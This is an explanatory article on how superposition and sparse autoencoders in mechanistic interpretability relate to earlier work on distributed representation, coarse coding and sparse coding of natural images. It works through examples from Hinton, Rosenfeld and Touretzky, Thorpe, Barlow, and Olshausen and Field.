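# Sparse autoencoders and superposition as rediscoveries of sparse coding and distributed representation

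## Features, neurons and the question of rediscovery

In superposition, an artificial neural network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions to keep them apart. The idea is used mainly in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) brought the word into the field, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) modelled the idea mathematically. Interpretability researchers have since tried to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite another network's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a long list.

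Much of this has precedents in earlier work. In the 1980s connectionists, who modelled the mind with simple neural networks, studied codes that spread each concept over many units. Neuroscientists described the visual cortex as using a sparse code for images, and mathematicians worked out when a few measurements are enough to recover a long vector whose entries are mostly zero. Language researchers split word vectors into separate meanings. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that "feature superposition isn't a novel idea."

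It matters in practice how much of the recent work is rediscovery, because earlier theory gives conditions under which features can and cannot be recovered. If the problem is the same, those conditions already apply to sparse autoencoders, and researchers don't need to find them again by trial and error.

### Features as directions

For each input, such as an image or a word in its context, a layer of a network produces a list of m numbers, one per neuron, called the activation vector, h. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", with a strength that is zero when the property is absent. Researchers have not settled on a definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three and did not commit to any. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, uses the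 word for a structure inside the network that corresponds to a concept. Here, "feature" means the property of the input, and "feature direction" means the vector that the feature adds to h when it is active.

Suppose that these additions simply sum. With n features of strengths f₁ to fₙ and feature directions w₁ to wₙ,

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ = Wf,

where f is the list of n strengths and W is the matrix, m rows by n columns, whose columns are the feature directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and the recovery methods, start from the same equation. It is linear only in the step from features to activations. The network may compute "is written in French" from the input in as complicated a way as it likes. Even so, the equation is an assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues regard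 it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

A neuron's activation is one entry of h, so it depends on one row of W. The neuron responds to one feature if that row has one large entry, and is polysemantic if the row has large entries for several unrelated features. Take a neuron with a weight of 0.7 on "is written in French" and 0.7 on "mentions a dog". An activation of 0.7 could come from a French text without dogs or an English text about a dog, and an observer who sees only this neuron cannot tell which. Chan (2024) argues in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* that polysemantic neurons are an observation and superposition is one explanation of it. A layer with fewer features than neurons can also have polysemantic neurons.

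Superposition in the strict sense requires the number of features, n, to exceed the number of dimensions, m. A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must then overlap, meaning that their inner product is nonzero. Mathematicians call such a set of directions overcomplete. Allowing slight overlap makes room for many more features, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Whether the overlap does harm depends on how many features are active together. Sparsity means that only a few features, k out of n, are active on any one input. With 10,000 features that are each active on one input in a thousand, k averages ten.

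### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case already contains the main trade-off. Let two features with non-negative strengths share a single neuron, with directions +1 and −1, so that

h = f₁ − f₂.

The features can be read back with the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The estimate of the first feature is ReLU(h), and the estimate of the second is ReLU(−h).

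If only the first feature is active, at strength 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the estimates are 0.8 and 0. If only the second is active, at 0.3, then h = −0.3 and the estimates are 0 and 0.3. The estimates are correct in both cases. But if both features are active at those strengths, then h = 0.5 and the estimates are 0.5 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.3. Interference is this kind of error, where a feature is misread because another feature with an overlapping direction is also active. When the two strengths are equal, h is zero, just as it is when neither feature is active, so no method could tell the two cases apart from h alone.

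Reading therefore fails only when both features are active. If the features are independent, this happens on 1% of inputs when each is active on 10% of them, and on 25% when each is active on half.

The ReLU matters as much as the sparsity. A linear readout, a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, cannot discard negative values. For features that are either off (0) or on (1), each with probability p, the best linear estimate of the first feature is p + h/2. At p = 0.1, it gives 0.6 instead of 1 when only the first feature is active, and −0.4 instead of 0 when only the second is. Such estimates are usually scored by R², the share of a feature's variance that the readout accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For this pair, Shi and colleagues calculate an R² of 1/2 for the linear readout, whatever the value of p, and 1 − p/(1 − p) for the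 ReLU readout.

| Each feature active on | Both active on | R², ReLU readout | R², best linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of inputs | 25% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10% of inputs | 1% | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 1% of inputs | 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.5 |

For dense features, the ReLU readout is useless and the linear readout is better. The two perform equally well at p = 1/3, and the ReLU readout's advantage grows as p falls below that.

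Two features can share one neuron, or the neuron can represent only the first feature, with the second guessed. Always guessing zero gives an average squared error of p. Sharing with a ReLU readout gives an error of 1 on each feature when both are active, or 2p² on average, which is smaller when p is below 1/2. A fairer comparison is with guessing the second feature's average, which has an error of p(1 − p), so sharing is better only when p is below 1/3. With a linear readout, sharing has no advantage, because it loses half the variance of each feature, while a dedicated neuron loses all the variance of one. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) extends the comparison to a layer of any width that already represents m features and adds one more opposite an existing one. For rare, independent features, the gain is of order p and the loss is of order p², so a layer that leaves out the extra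 feature is never optimal.

Because the outcome depends on the readout, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto et al., 2026) includes the readout in its definition of superposition. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of some other feature, and a single decoder must recover every feature with an R² of at least 1 − ε, for a chosen tolerance ε. A feature's superposition is linear if a linear decoder suffices for it, and non-linear otherwise. The pair above is in non-linear superposition, and with a tolerance of 10% it meets the definition when each feature is active on no more than about 9% of inputs.

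In this example, the activation 0.5 could come from strengths 0.5 and 0, 0.8 and 0.3, 1 and 0.5, or infinitely many other pairs. The ReLU readout always returns the pair with at most one active feature. In the same way, whenever n exceeds m, the equation h = Wf has infinitely many solutions for f, and sparsity is the extra assumption that singles one out. Compressed sensing theory describes when this works for a known W. In a trained network W is unknown, and Klindt and colleagues (2025) argue in *From superposition to sparse codes* that this case requires sparse coding.

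Sparse coding represents each data point as a combination of a few directions from a set. The set is called the dictionary, each direction is an atom, and the coefficients that combine the atoms form the code. Dictionary learning also learns the atoms from data, and a sparse autoencoder is one way to do this. A learned atom is an estimate that may or may not match one of the network's feature directions.

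### Four relations between later and earlier work

"Rediscovery" covers several different things, and a single paper can stand in a different relation to its predecessors for each claim it contains.

Rediscovery in the literal sense means reaching a result without knowing that somebody else already had. Elhage and colleagues devised a measure of the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies, which is one half for each feature of the pair above. They found in experiments that these fractions add up to roughly the number of dimensions. Fred Zhang, then a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, explained why in a comment published with the article. When the feature directions are well spread out, the measure nearly equals the leverage score, a standard quantity in numerical linear algebra, and leverage scores always sum to the rank of the matrix.

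In acknowledged borrowing, later researchers adopt a method or theorem and credit its source. Dictionary learning entered interpretability this way. Anthropic's interpretability team called it "a well-established set of tools" in *Circuits Updates — May 2023* and pointed to the sparse autoencoder that Lee Sharkey and colleagues had already tried. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) says that AI safety researchers "imported" compressed sensing. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders directly to decades of work on sparse coding.

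Whether researchers borrowed an idea or re-derived it depends on what they had read, and reference lists are weaker evidence of that than they seem. Elhage and colleagues, for example, expanded their published discussion of earlier work after readers wrote to them, and they thank two colleagues for pointing out related work "we originally missed".

The most contentious relation between the newer and older work is renaming. Casper (2023), in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, argued that polysemanticity and superposition were largely new words for entanglement, the mixing of separate factors of variation across a network's units, which machine-learning researchers had studied under that name since about 2012. Casper argued that two groups were now working on the same problem without reading each other, but credited Elhage and colleagues with discussing earlier work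 far more thoroughly than the articles before theirs.

Chan's post contains, in effect, a reply to the charge of renaming. Work on disentangling representations almost always assumes fewer underlying factors than dimensions, so some change of axes gives every factor its own axis, and the task is to find it. No such change exists when there are more features than dimensions. Chan admits to only a shallow look at that literature, but the algebra holds regardless. So the charge is right about polysemantic neurons in general but not about superposition in the strict sense.

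An old term can also cover two different kinds of code. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) took an example from a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which four shapes each appear in four colours. Eight neurons can represent the sixteen combinations, one for each shape and one for each colour. Four on-off neurons can also represent them, with an arbitrary pattern for each combination. People have called both codes "distributed", but only the second represents more features than it has neurons. Olah thought it likely that someone had drawn this distinction before and asked readers for references.

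Finally, a result is new if the earlier definitions, theorems and experiments do not contain it. Elhage and colleagues claimed their demonstration was new in this sense because they knew of no earlier work showing unambiguously that feature superposition occurs in a neural network. They also noted that neuroscientists usually treat neurons as the sparse code and the outside world as the data, whereas interpretability researchers treat the neurons' activity as the data and look for a sparse code behind it. This reversal complicates any verdict on sparse autoencoders, because an old method can produce new facts when applied to a new object.

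### Ten cases, 1984 to 2026

Any starting date is somewhat arbitrary. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) begins its list of early work on distributed representations with Frank Rosenblatt in 1961, and Barez and colleagues cite work by Horace Barlow from the same year for the idea that brains use sparse codes. The technical history picks up in the 1980s.

- **1984–1986:** Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues set out distributed representation and coarse coding, in which many units jointly represent each item.
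- **1996:** Bruno Olshausen and David Field learn a sparse code for natural images and compare it with cells in the visual cortex.
- **2006:** David Donoho, and separately Emmanuel Candès and colleagues, publish the central results of compressed sensing.
- **2011:** Sivan Gleichman and Yonina Eldar pose blind compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse vectors without full knowledge of how they were compressed.
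- **2013:** Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analyse mixed selectivity, the response of neurons in the prefrontal cortex to combinations of task variables.
- **2016:** Sanjeev Arora and colleagues use sparse coding to split the vector of an ambiguous word into its senses.
- **2022:** Elhage and colleagues train toy models to find out when superposition arises.
- **2022–2024:** Sharkey and colleagues try a sparse autoencoder on artificial data, and several groups then apply the method to language models.
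- **2023–2026:** Researchers document sparse autoencoders that split one feature into several, understate its strength or learn different features on a second run.
- **2025–2026:** Researchers test whether the recovered features belong to the network at all, in part by comparison with autoencoders whose directions stay close to their random starting values.

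## Distributed representation and coarse coding in connectionism

Connectionists in the 1980s built models of memory, reading and perception from simple interconnected units, and they had to decide how those units would represent items. The simplest scheme, a local representation, gives every item its own unit. Geoffrey Hinton described the alternative, a distributed representation, in a 1984 Carnegie Mellon University technical report that became the chapter *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). In a distributed representation, each item activates a pattern of many units, and each unit belongs to the patterns of many items.

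Hinton argued for coarse coding largely on grounds of efficiency. An on-off unit conveys the most information, one bit, when it is on half the time. A unit reserved for one rare item might be on 1% of the time, and would then convey only 0.08 bits. In coarse coding, each unit responds to many items, so it is on more often and conveys more information.

### Larger fields, finer positions

Suppose a network uses m on-off units to represent the position of a dot in a square. One group of units could represent the horizontal position and another the vertical. That works for a single dot, but two dots turn on two units in each group, and the active units don't indicate which horizontal position goes with which vertical one. This ambiguity is called the binding problem. A network can avoid it by dividing the square into small cells with one unit each, but this takes many units. A thousand units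 make a grid of about 32 by 32, so they distinguish only 32 positions along each side. In a space of d dimensions, accuracy grows only as the dth root of m.

Coarse coding gives each unit a large circular zone, its receptive field, and scatters the zones at random so that they overlap heavily. A dot turns on every unit whose zone contains it. To measure the accuracy of this code, Hinton and colleagues counted how often the pattern of active units changes as the dot moves along a straight line. It changes each time the dot enters or leaves a zone, so every zone on the line contributes two changes. The line passes through a zone if the zone's centre lies within one radius, r, of the line. In a square, those centres fill a strip of width 2r, and their number is proportional to m × r. In d dimensions the strip becomes a cylinder whose cross-section grows as the (d − 1)th power of the radius,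 which gives

accuracy ∝ m · r^(d−1).

If 1,000 units have circular receptive fields of radius 0.1 scattered over a square of side 1, a line across the square passes through about 200 fields. The pattern of active units changes as the line enters and leaves each field, or about 400 times in all. A grid with one unit per cell would need 160,000 units to match that accuracy. A dot in the square activates about 31 units, which together locate it much more precisely than any one of them could. The gain from larger fields increases with the number of dimensions. In a six-dimensional space, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 32 with the same number of units.

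In one dimension the radius drops out of the formula, so coarse coding gains nothing. Hinton makes this point in his University of Toronto lecture slides and illustrates the saving in two dimensions with three overlapping arrays of coarse cells, each cell covering a 3 by 3 block of fine ones. Each array needs a ninth as many units as the fine grid, so the three together need a third.

### The warning about crowding

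Hinton and colleagues wrote that coarse coding is "only effective when the features that must be represented are relatively sparse." A feature here is something like a dot at one position. When many dots crowd together, each zone contains several of them, and many different arrangements produce the same pattern of active units. Their rule of thumb was that a zone's diameter should be about the same as the spacing between dots present at the same time. In the example above, that allows about 25 dots in the square, with an average of 0.8 dots per zone.

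Their reason follows from the argument about idle units. If the features are so dense that a local code would keep its units on half the time, there is no spare capacity to exploit, and coarse coding can only make matters worse. Others understood this too. Sullins's *Value Cell Encoding Strategies* (1985) started from the observation that a system typically must store only a very small fraction of the possible values.

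The sparsity condition in the 2022 toy models follows the same logic. Elhage and colleagues gave a small network five features and two dimensions. It represented only the two most important features when all were dense, and began to store others in superposition as the features became sparser. But the two conditions differ in what counts as a collision. Dots have positions, so two dots at opposite corners of the square never interfere, however often they appear together. The features in the toy models have no built-in distances. Training determines which of them share directions, and collisions depend on how often features are active together.

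The 1986 chapter also describes a limit on when coarse coding is useful. If a pattern's effect on the rest of the network is the sum of the effects of its active units, nearby features inevitably have similar effects. Coarse coding therefore suits tasks in which the right response to a feature is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. Hinton and colleagues saw no point in coarse coding if the network had to recode everything into finely tuned units before acting on it. A sparse autoencoder does this recoding, but for human observers rather than for the network.

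### Word sets and ghosts

Coarse coding does not need a physical space. Hinton and colleagues replaced the zone with an arbitrary set of items and worked through a network that links written words to their meanings. Each middle unit responds to any of w words, and each word turns on u such units. A unit sends input to every element of meaning that occurs in any of its words, and an element turns on only if all u active units support it. The correct elements always turn on. A wrong one does so if every active set happens to contain another word with that element. If the element belongs to a proportion p of all words, the probability of this error is

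f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u.

With 20 words per unit and 10 units per word, the network has twice as many words as middle units. If 1% of words share the element, the error probability is about 1 in 40 million. If 10% share it, the probability is 0.23. Overlap again explains why the code works when meanings are sparse. Hinton and colleagues already used the word "interference" for the harm that overlap causes when items are unrelated. When items are alike, the same overlap helps, and they called this generalisation. For example, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also raise its estimate that gorillas like them.

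The closest precedent for superposition in the strict sense came two years later. Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988), in *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, studied memories in which each of n symbols is represented by an arbitrary set of units. Storing a symbol turns on all its units, and a symbol counts as present if all its units are on. They intended these memories for cases where k, the number of symbols stored at once, is much smaller than m, the number of units, which is much smaller than n. As the memory fills, some symbol that nobody stored will eventually have all its units on. They called such a symbol a ghost, and pointed out that one cannot, in general, tell a ghost from a stored symbol by inspecting the memory.

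They also calculated when ghosts appear. Suppose that each unit joins each symbol's pattern at random with probability s. After k symbols have gone in, a given unit is still off with probability (1 − s)^k. An absent symbol escapes becoming a ghost only if its pattern includes a unit that is off, so it becomes one with probability [1 − s(1 − s)^k]^m. Multiplying by n gives the approximate chance, P, of any ghost at all. The best choice of s is 1/(k + 1), and for large k the memory then needs

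m ≈ e · k · ln(n/P)

units, where e is about 2.718. The cost is proportional to the number of symbols stored at once, but it grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible symbols. A similar product of k and a logarithm turns up in compressed sensing.

Rosenfeld and Touretzky checked the formula on a working system, a network by Touretzky and Hinton that applied if-then rules to facts in a memory of 2,000 units. The facts were triples of letters from a 25-letter alphabet. A local code would have needed one unit for each of the 15,625 possible triples, whereas each unit in this memory responded to 216 of them. In each of 10,000 trials, they stored random triples until the first ghost appeared. The risk of a ghost reached 1% at 48 stored triples, compared with a predicted 51.

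This memory represents almost eight times as many items as it has units, and reads them back reliably because few are present at a time. A unit that belongs to two stored patterns is simply on, whereas in the linear equation h = Wf its activation would be the sum of the two contributions. The memory also needs a non-linear readout, because a symbol counts as present only when its whole pattern is on.

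### Sixteen coloured shapes in four codes

Thorpe's example has only sixteen coloured shapes, so it is possible to see exactly what each kind of code gives up. The eight-neuron and four-neuron codes that Olah contrasted are two of the four that Thorpe placed between the local and distributed extremes. In this example, every neuron is on or off, and a linear readout selects an object if the weighted sum of the neurons' activities exceeds a threshold.

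The local code has 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. A readout can select any set of objects by putting a weight of 1 on their neurons and 0 on the others.

The semi-local code has eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes. A readout can select everything red, every circle, or red circles alone, but it cannot select red circles and blue squares while rejecting red squares and blue circles. Each object's score is a colour weight plus a shape weight, so the two wanted objects have the same total score as the two unwanted ones, and no threshold can separate them. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart had described the same problem with letters. "Wig" and "leg" are words and "weg" and "lig" are not, so no weights on single letters can separate the words from the non-words. They solved this by adding units for the pairs "wi" and "le".

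In the semi-distributed code, the colours overlap on a few neurons and the shapes overlap on others. In Olah's illustration, neurons A and B together stand for green, and D and E for square. Six neurons are enough for such a code. Three of them can give the four colours the patterns AB, AC, BC and ABC, and the other three can do the same for the shapes. The sum A + B − C is 2 for green and at most 1 for the other colours, so green can still be read out. When only one object is present, a readout of these six neurons can select any set of objects that a readout of the eight can. But if green (AB) and the colour AC appear together, all three colour neurons turn on, producing the pattern of the fourth colour, which is a ghost in Rosenfeld and Touretzky's sense.

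The dense code uses four neurons and assigns the 16 possible patterns to the objects arbitrarily, one each. A readout can still pick out any single object, with a weight of +1 on the neurons that should be on and −1 on the others. But each colour consists of four scattered patterns, and a single threshold can separate four patterns from the other 12 for only 88 of the 1,820 possible sets of four. A given colour therefore has about a one in twenty chance of being readable.

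| Code | Neurons | Select one object | Select a colour or shape | Select any set | Two objects at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | yes | yes | yes | clear |
| Semi-local | 8 | yes | yes | no | pairing lost |
| Semi-distributed | 6 | yes | yes | no | pairing lost, colours can merge |
| Dense | 4 | yes | rarely | no | patterns merge |

### When patterns blend

Connectionists expected the most trouble in the last column of the table. In the semi-local code, a red circle beside a blue square turns on the same four neurons as a red square beside a blue circle. Christoph von der Malsburg named the general difficulty the "superposition catastrophe" in 1986. When several distributed patterns are active together, they can form a blend whose parts can't be recovered.

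Some psychologists thought this explained why some neurons respond to only one kind of thing, such as a cell in a macaque's visual cortex that responded to images of hands. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues trained a recurrent network, whose connections carry its activity forward in time, to keep several words in memory at once. The network learned highly selective units, many of which responded to a single letter or word.

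Most connectionists thought a network needed distributed codes to cope with unfamiliar words. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues tested this in a second study, reported in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (2015). They trained a network with 200 hidden units to repeat lists of up to nine words in order. Each word combined one of ten opening consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten closing consonants. One version learned 30 of the 1,000 possible words and the other learned 300, and each was trained until it could repeat six familiar words about half the time. The version with the small vocabulary failed badly on new words, while the one with the large vocabulary repeated them very well, and this was the version that had developed local codes. It cannot have used one unit per word, because it had learned more words than it had hidden units.

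Bowers and colleagues claim that local codes emerge when a network must both hold several items at once and handle new ones. They accept that holding several items does not always require selective units, because Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut had earlier built a similar network that recalled lists of familiar letters with a distributed code.

The word "catastrophe" also suggests a sharper break than the mathematics supports. Touretzky and Hinton's memory could hold 48 overlapping patterns before the risk of even one ghost reached 1%. Garagnani (2024), in *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks to support cognitive superposition*, still denies that standard feed-forward networks can keep several concepts active together. Overlap alone does not establish such a limit, because interference between patterns depends on how many are active and how many units they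 share.

Adding neurons of the same kind can separate merged patterns, but it does not restore lost pairings. To keep the pairings, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart proposed combining the pattern for each part with the pattern for its role into one new pattern, and representing the whole as the sum of these combinations. Paul Smolensky formalized this idea with tensor products, and Rosenfeld and Touretzky report his finding that their letter-triple memory was a special case. Later researchers developed a family of such schemes, now known as vector symbolic architectures.

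One common version gives every concept a long random list of +1s and −1s. It binds "red" to "circle" by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and represents a scene by adding up the bound pairs, as in red × circle + blue × square. Multiplying the scene by "red" cancels the first "red", because every entry squared is 1. This leaves "circle" plus a term that resembles no known concept, so the nearest match in the list of all concepts is "circle". Restricting the answer to a known list removes the interference, which is also what a sparsity assumption does.

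### Composition and superposition

Olah argues that Thorpe's semi-local and dense codes save neurons in different ways, so the codes do not lie on a single scale from local to distributed. The semi-local code uses composition, describing an object by independent features that each have their own neuron. The dense code uses superposition, packing unrelated items into shared neurons. People credit distributed representations with generalising to new cases and with representing more features than there are neurons. Olah attributes the first benefit to composition and the second to superposition, and argues that a network has to trade them against each other.

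A layer can represent more features when fewer of them are active at once. A layer of m on-off neurons has 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so n cannot exceed m. If only one feature occurs at a time, each needs only one pattern, and the layer can represent 2^m features, though retrieving them then requires a non-linear readout. Sparse features lie in between. Only a few occur together, and the combinations that never occur leave patterns free for other features.

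Touretzky and Hinton's memory would need 15,625 units to represent every possible combination of its 15,625 letter triples. If it only had to store 48 triples at a time, the minimum would fall to about 466. The network used 2,000, roughly four times that minimum, to keep readout simple and the risk of ghosts low.

Several people had at least partly drawn the distinction between composition and superposition before Olah. The philosopher Tim van Gelder found researchers using "distributed" in several senses and looked for what the genuine cases had in common. Van Gelder's doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), identified the common feature as superposition, "multiple contents represented over the same space". According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, van Gelder separated superposition from two weaker ideas in a 1991 chapter. A representation can be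 extended, meaning that it uses many units for each item, or coarse-coded, meaning that its units have broad and overlapping receptive fields, but neither property makes it distributed in van Gelder's sense.

Van Gelder's notion of superposition is broader than the one in interpretability research, however. Two items are superposed to the extent that the same resources represent both, and his definition doesn't require more features than dimensions. The textbook's example is a network whose units stand for features shared by several concepts, and by that standard Thorpe's semi-local code is superposed too. Olah would classify both as composition. Van Gelder later doubted the whole approach, writing in an encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, that defining distribution by how items map onto resources "may be misguided".

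Andy Clark's *Superpositional connectionism* (1993) comes closer to Olah's division. Clark conceded to a critic that classical symbolic programs also break concepts into small features. He thought connectionism was distinctive because it created many distributed representations and superposed them in one system. This separates composition out of features from superposed storage, but Clark was interested in what happens when a network learns new tasks, and the abstract doesn't mention the two competing for a limited number of neurons. The terms continued to cause confusion, and Spratling (2005) still complained in *Local versus distributed* that "local" and "distributed" were a poor way to classify neural codes.

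The clearest anticipation is in Rosenfeld and Touretzky's paper. Its introduction distinguishes memories in which each unit stands for a semantic feature, and a concept is an intersection of features, from memories in which a concept is an arbitrary set of units and no single unit determines its meaning. Olah draws the same distinction between semi-local and dense codes. Rosenfeld and Touretzky also discussed a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs, whose units stood for combinations of phonetic features. They noted that such structure reduces capacity somewhat but allowed the network to generalise to verbs it had not been trained on.

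Olah's note adds a counting argument that both strategies draw on the same limited capacity, and raises the question of what a linear readout can extract from each. Rosenfeld and Touretzky did not need to discover their patterns, because the designer of a memory assigned them and could look them up. When a network learns its own code, there is no list of assigned patterns to consult.

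## Sparse coding of natural images

By the 1950s physiologists could record from cells in the visual system and find out what made them fire, but they had no principle that predicted what a cell should respond to. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, the Cambridge physiologist Horace Barlow (1961) compared studying the cells without such a principle to studying a wing without knowing that birds fly.

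### Economy of impulses

Barlow's main hypothesis was that each relay along a sensory pathway recodes its messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy is the share of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused. In Barlow's account, a good code saves nerve impulses by giving the most common inputs the outputs with the fewest impulses.

Barlow illustrated this with two fibres, A and B, that enter a relay and two others, X and Y, that leave it. Suppose that in 1,000 short intervals neither input fires in 900, A fires alone in 50, both fire in 45 and B fires alone in 5. The reversible code that uses the fewest impulses leaves both outputs silent for the most common input pattern and fires both for the rarest. X can then fire whenever exactly one input fires, and Y whenever B does. This reduces the total from 145 impulses to 105 without losing information.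 An experimenter who tested each input separately would struggle to discover that X signals a difference between A and B.

Barlow also noted that the sensory cortex has vastly more cells than incoming fibres, and that a larger channel needs fewer impulses to carry the same information. He suggested that a few active cells, or even one, might represent everything an animal senses at a given instant. A writer can evoke a complex scene at four words a second from a vocabulary of about 10,000, and the cortex might have a vocabulary of a million cells. Barlow offered this "for entertainment only". Hinton and colleagues used the opposite reasoning to argue for coarse coding. They treated an idle unit as wasted capacity, whereas idle neurons waste nothing if the aim is only to limit impulses.

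Forty years later, Barlow (2001) gave up part of the hypothesis in *Redundancy reduction revisited*. He pointed out that about two million optic nerve fibres feed roughly a billion neurons in the primary visual cortex, V1, and that recordings from unanaesthetised animals had raised estimates of how often those neurons fire. The code's capacity therefore probably grows on the way to the cortex. Since the information cannot grow, redundancy must increase.

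A tightly compressed code would also be bad for learning. An animal needs to know how often something has happened, and a neuron that takes part in many patterns cannot keep a separate count for any of them. In a simple model by Barlow and Tony Gardner-Medwin, accurate counts for R different inputs take about R neurons, although log₂ R are enough to tell the inputs apart. For 1,000 inputs, that is about 1,000 neurons instead of 10. Barlow still wanted few neurons to be active at once, but now because this makes regularities in the input easy to see.

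Peter Földiák had meanwhile shown how a network could learn a code of this kind. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) summarises his 1990 network. The connection from an input to an output strengthens when both are active. Two outputs that fire together more often than chance come to inhibit each other, which pushes them to respond to different things. Each output also adjusts its threshold until it is active for a set fraction of input patterns.

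One of Földiák's tests used images of 8 by 8 pixels. Each of the 16 possible horizontal and vertical lines appeared with probability 1/8, so images contained two lines on average. The network had 16 outputs and had to discover the lines from the images alone. With 16 features in 64 dimensions, this was an easier problem than superposition.

### Learning a dictionary from photographs

Simple cells in V1 respond to a small region of the visual field and prefer edges or bars at a particular angle and scale. Several groups had tried to derive these properties from the statistics of images, often with principal components analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. The resulting components spread over the whole image patch because the method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient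 coding*, showed that pairwise statistics miss the structure of an edge, since describing an oriented line takes the joint statistics of at least three points.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell, conjectured that a few items from a large set are enough to describe any natural image. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, looked for the set that makes this true. Write an image patch as a list x of m pixel values, and approximate it by a weighted sum of n atoms d₁ to dₙ, each of which is itself a small picture:

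x ≈ x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ.

The coefficients a₁ to aₙ are the code, and they change from patch to patch while the atoms stay the same. Olshausen and Field minimised the cost

E = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ),

where j runs over pixels and i over atoms. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second charges for activity in the code, with λ setting how heavily and σ fixing the scale of the coefficients. For S(u) they tried log(1 + u²), |u| and −exp(−u²), with similar results.

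All three functions favour codes that concentrate activity in a few coefficients. With σ = 1, for example, a code with one coefficient of 2 and three zeros has the same sum of squares as a code with four coefficients of 1, but the log(1 + u²) penalty is 1.61 for the first and 2.77 for the second. George Harpur pointed out to them that minimising E amounts to finding the most probable code if the pixels carry Gaussian noise and each coefficient comes from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and long tails.

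Neither the atoms nor the codes are known at the start, so the algorithm alternates between them. With the atoms fixed, it finds the best code for each patch by letting every coefficient move downhill on E:

rate of change of aᵢ = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ),

up to constant factors. Here j runs over atoms, bᵢ is the inner product of atom i with the patch, and Cᵢⱼ is the inner product of atoms i and j. The first term measures how well the atom matches the patch. The second subtracts whatever the active atoms already account for, and the third pulls the coefficient towards zero.

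Suppose two atoms of length 1 have an inner product of 0.8, and the patch is exactly the first atom. The match scores are 1 and 0.8, so using them as coefficients would make both atoms appear strongly present. Sparse coding subtracts 0.8 from the second atom's score once the first coefficient reaches 1, reducing that score to 0. Apart from the small effect of the sparsity penalty, the final coefficients are 1 and 0, which is correct.

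The algorithm then holds the codes fixed and changes each atom by a small step in the direction of

⟨(x − x̂) aᵢ⟩,

the average leftover error weighted by how active the atom was. An atom thus shifts towards whatever the reconstruction missed when that atom was in use. Olshausen and Field also had to control the atoms' lengths, which they adjusted to keep the variance of every coefficient equal. Otherwise the algorithm could double an atom and halve its coefficient, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged and lowers the sparsity cost for free.

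They first tried the method on artificial images with a known composition: random pixels, random gratings, and overlapping Gabor functions, which are striped patches that fade out towards their edges. Starting from random atoms, it recovered the components in all three cases. Theorems on when such recovery must succeed came later. Sharkey and colleagues ran the same kind of check on a sparse autoencoder in 2022.

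Olshausen and Field used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. They filtered the images to even out the strength of different spatial frequencies, because squared error otherwise gives too much weight to the broad, blurry variations that dominate natural scenes. They then trained 192 atoms on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and the atoms settled after about 400,000 patches. Nearly all were localised, oriented and tuned to a particular scale.

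| | Learned code | Simple cells |
|---|---|---|
| Range of spatial frequencies | 1.1 octaves | about 1.5 octaves |
| Length relative to width | 1.3 | about 2 |

The code reproduced the patches with an error of 10% of their variance. Kurtosis, which is high for a distribution with a sharp peak and long tails, was 20 for the learned coefficients. It was already 7 with the random starting atoms, because the inference step makes any code sparser. Researchers raised this point again decades later in arguments over random dictionaries.

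The best-known result of sparse coding used a dictionary of 192 atoms, fewer than the 256 pixels in each patch, although filtering had removed much of the fine detail and so lowered the effective dimension. The companion paper used 144 atoms on patches of 144 pixels. The method already allowed for more atoms than dimensions, and Olshausen and Field (1997) studied that case directly in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*.

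### What the match said about the brain

Olshausen and Field concluded that two objectives, preserving information and keeping the code sparse, are sufficient to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. They also wrote that the outcome "should not come as a surprise", since natural images contain localised, oriented structures and the dictionary's atoms reflect them. The dictionary is therefore evidence about photographs at least as much as about cortex.

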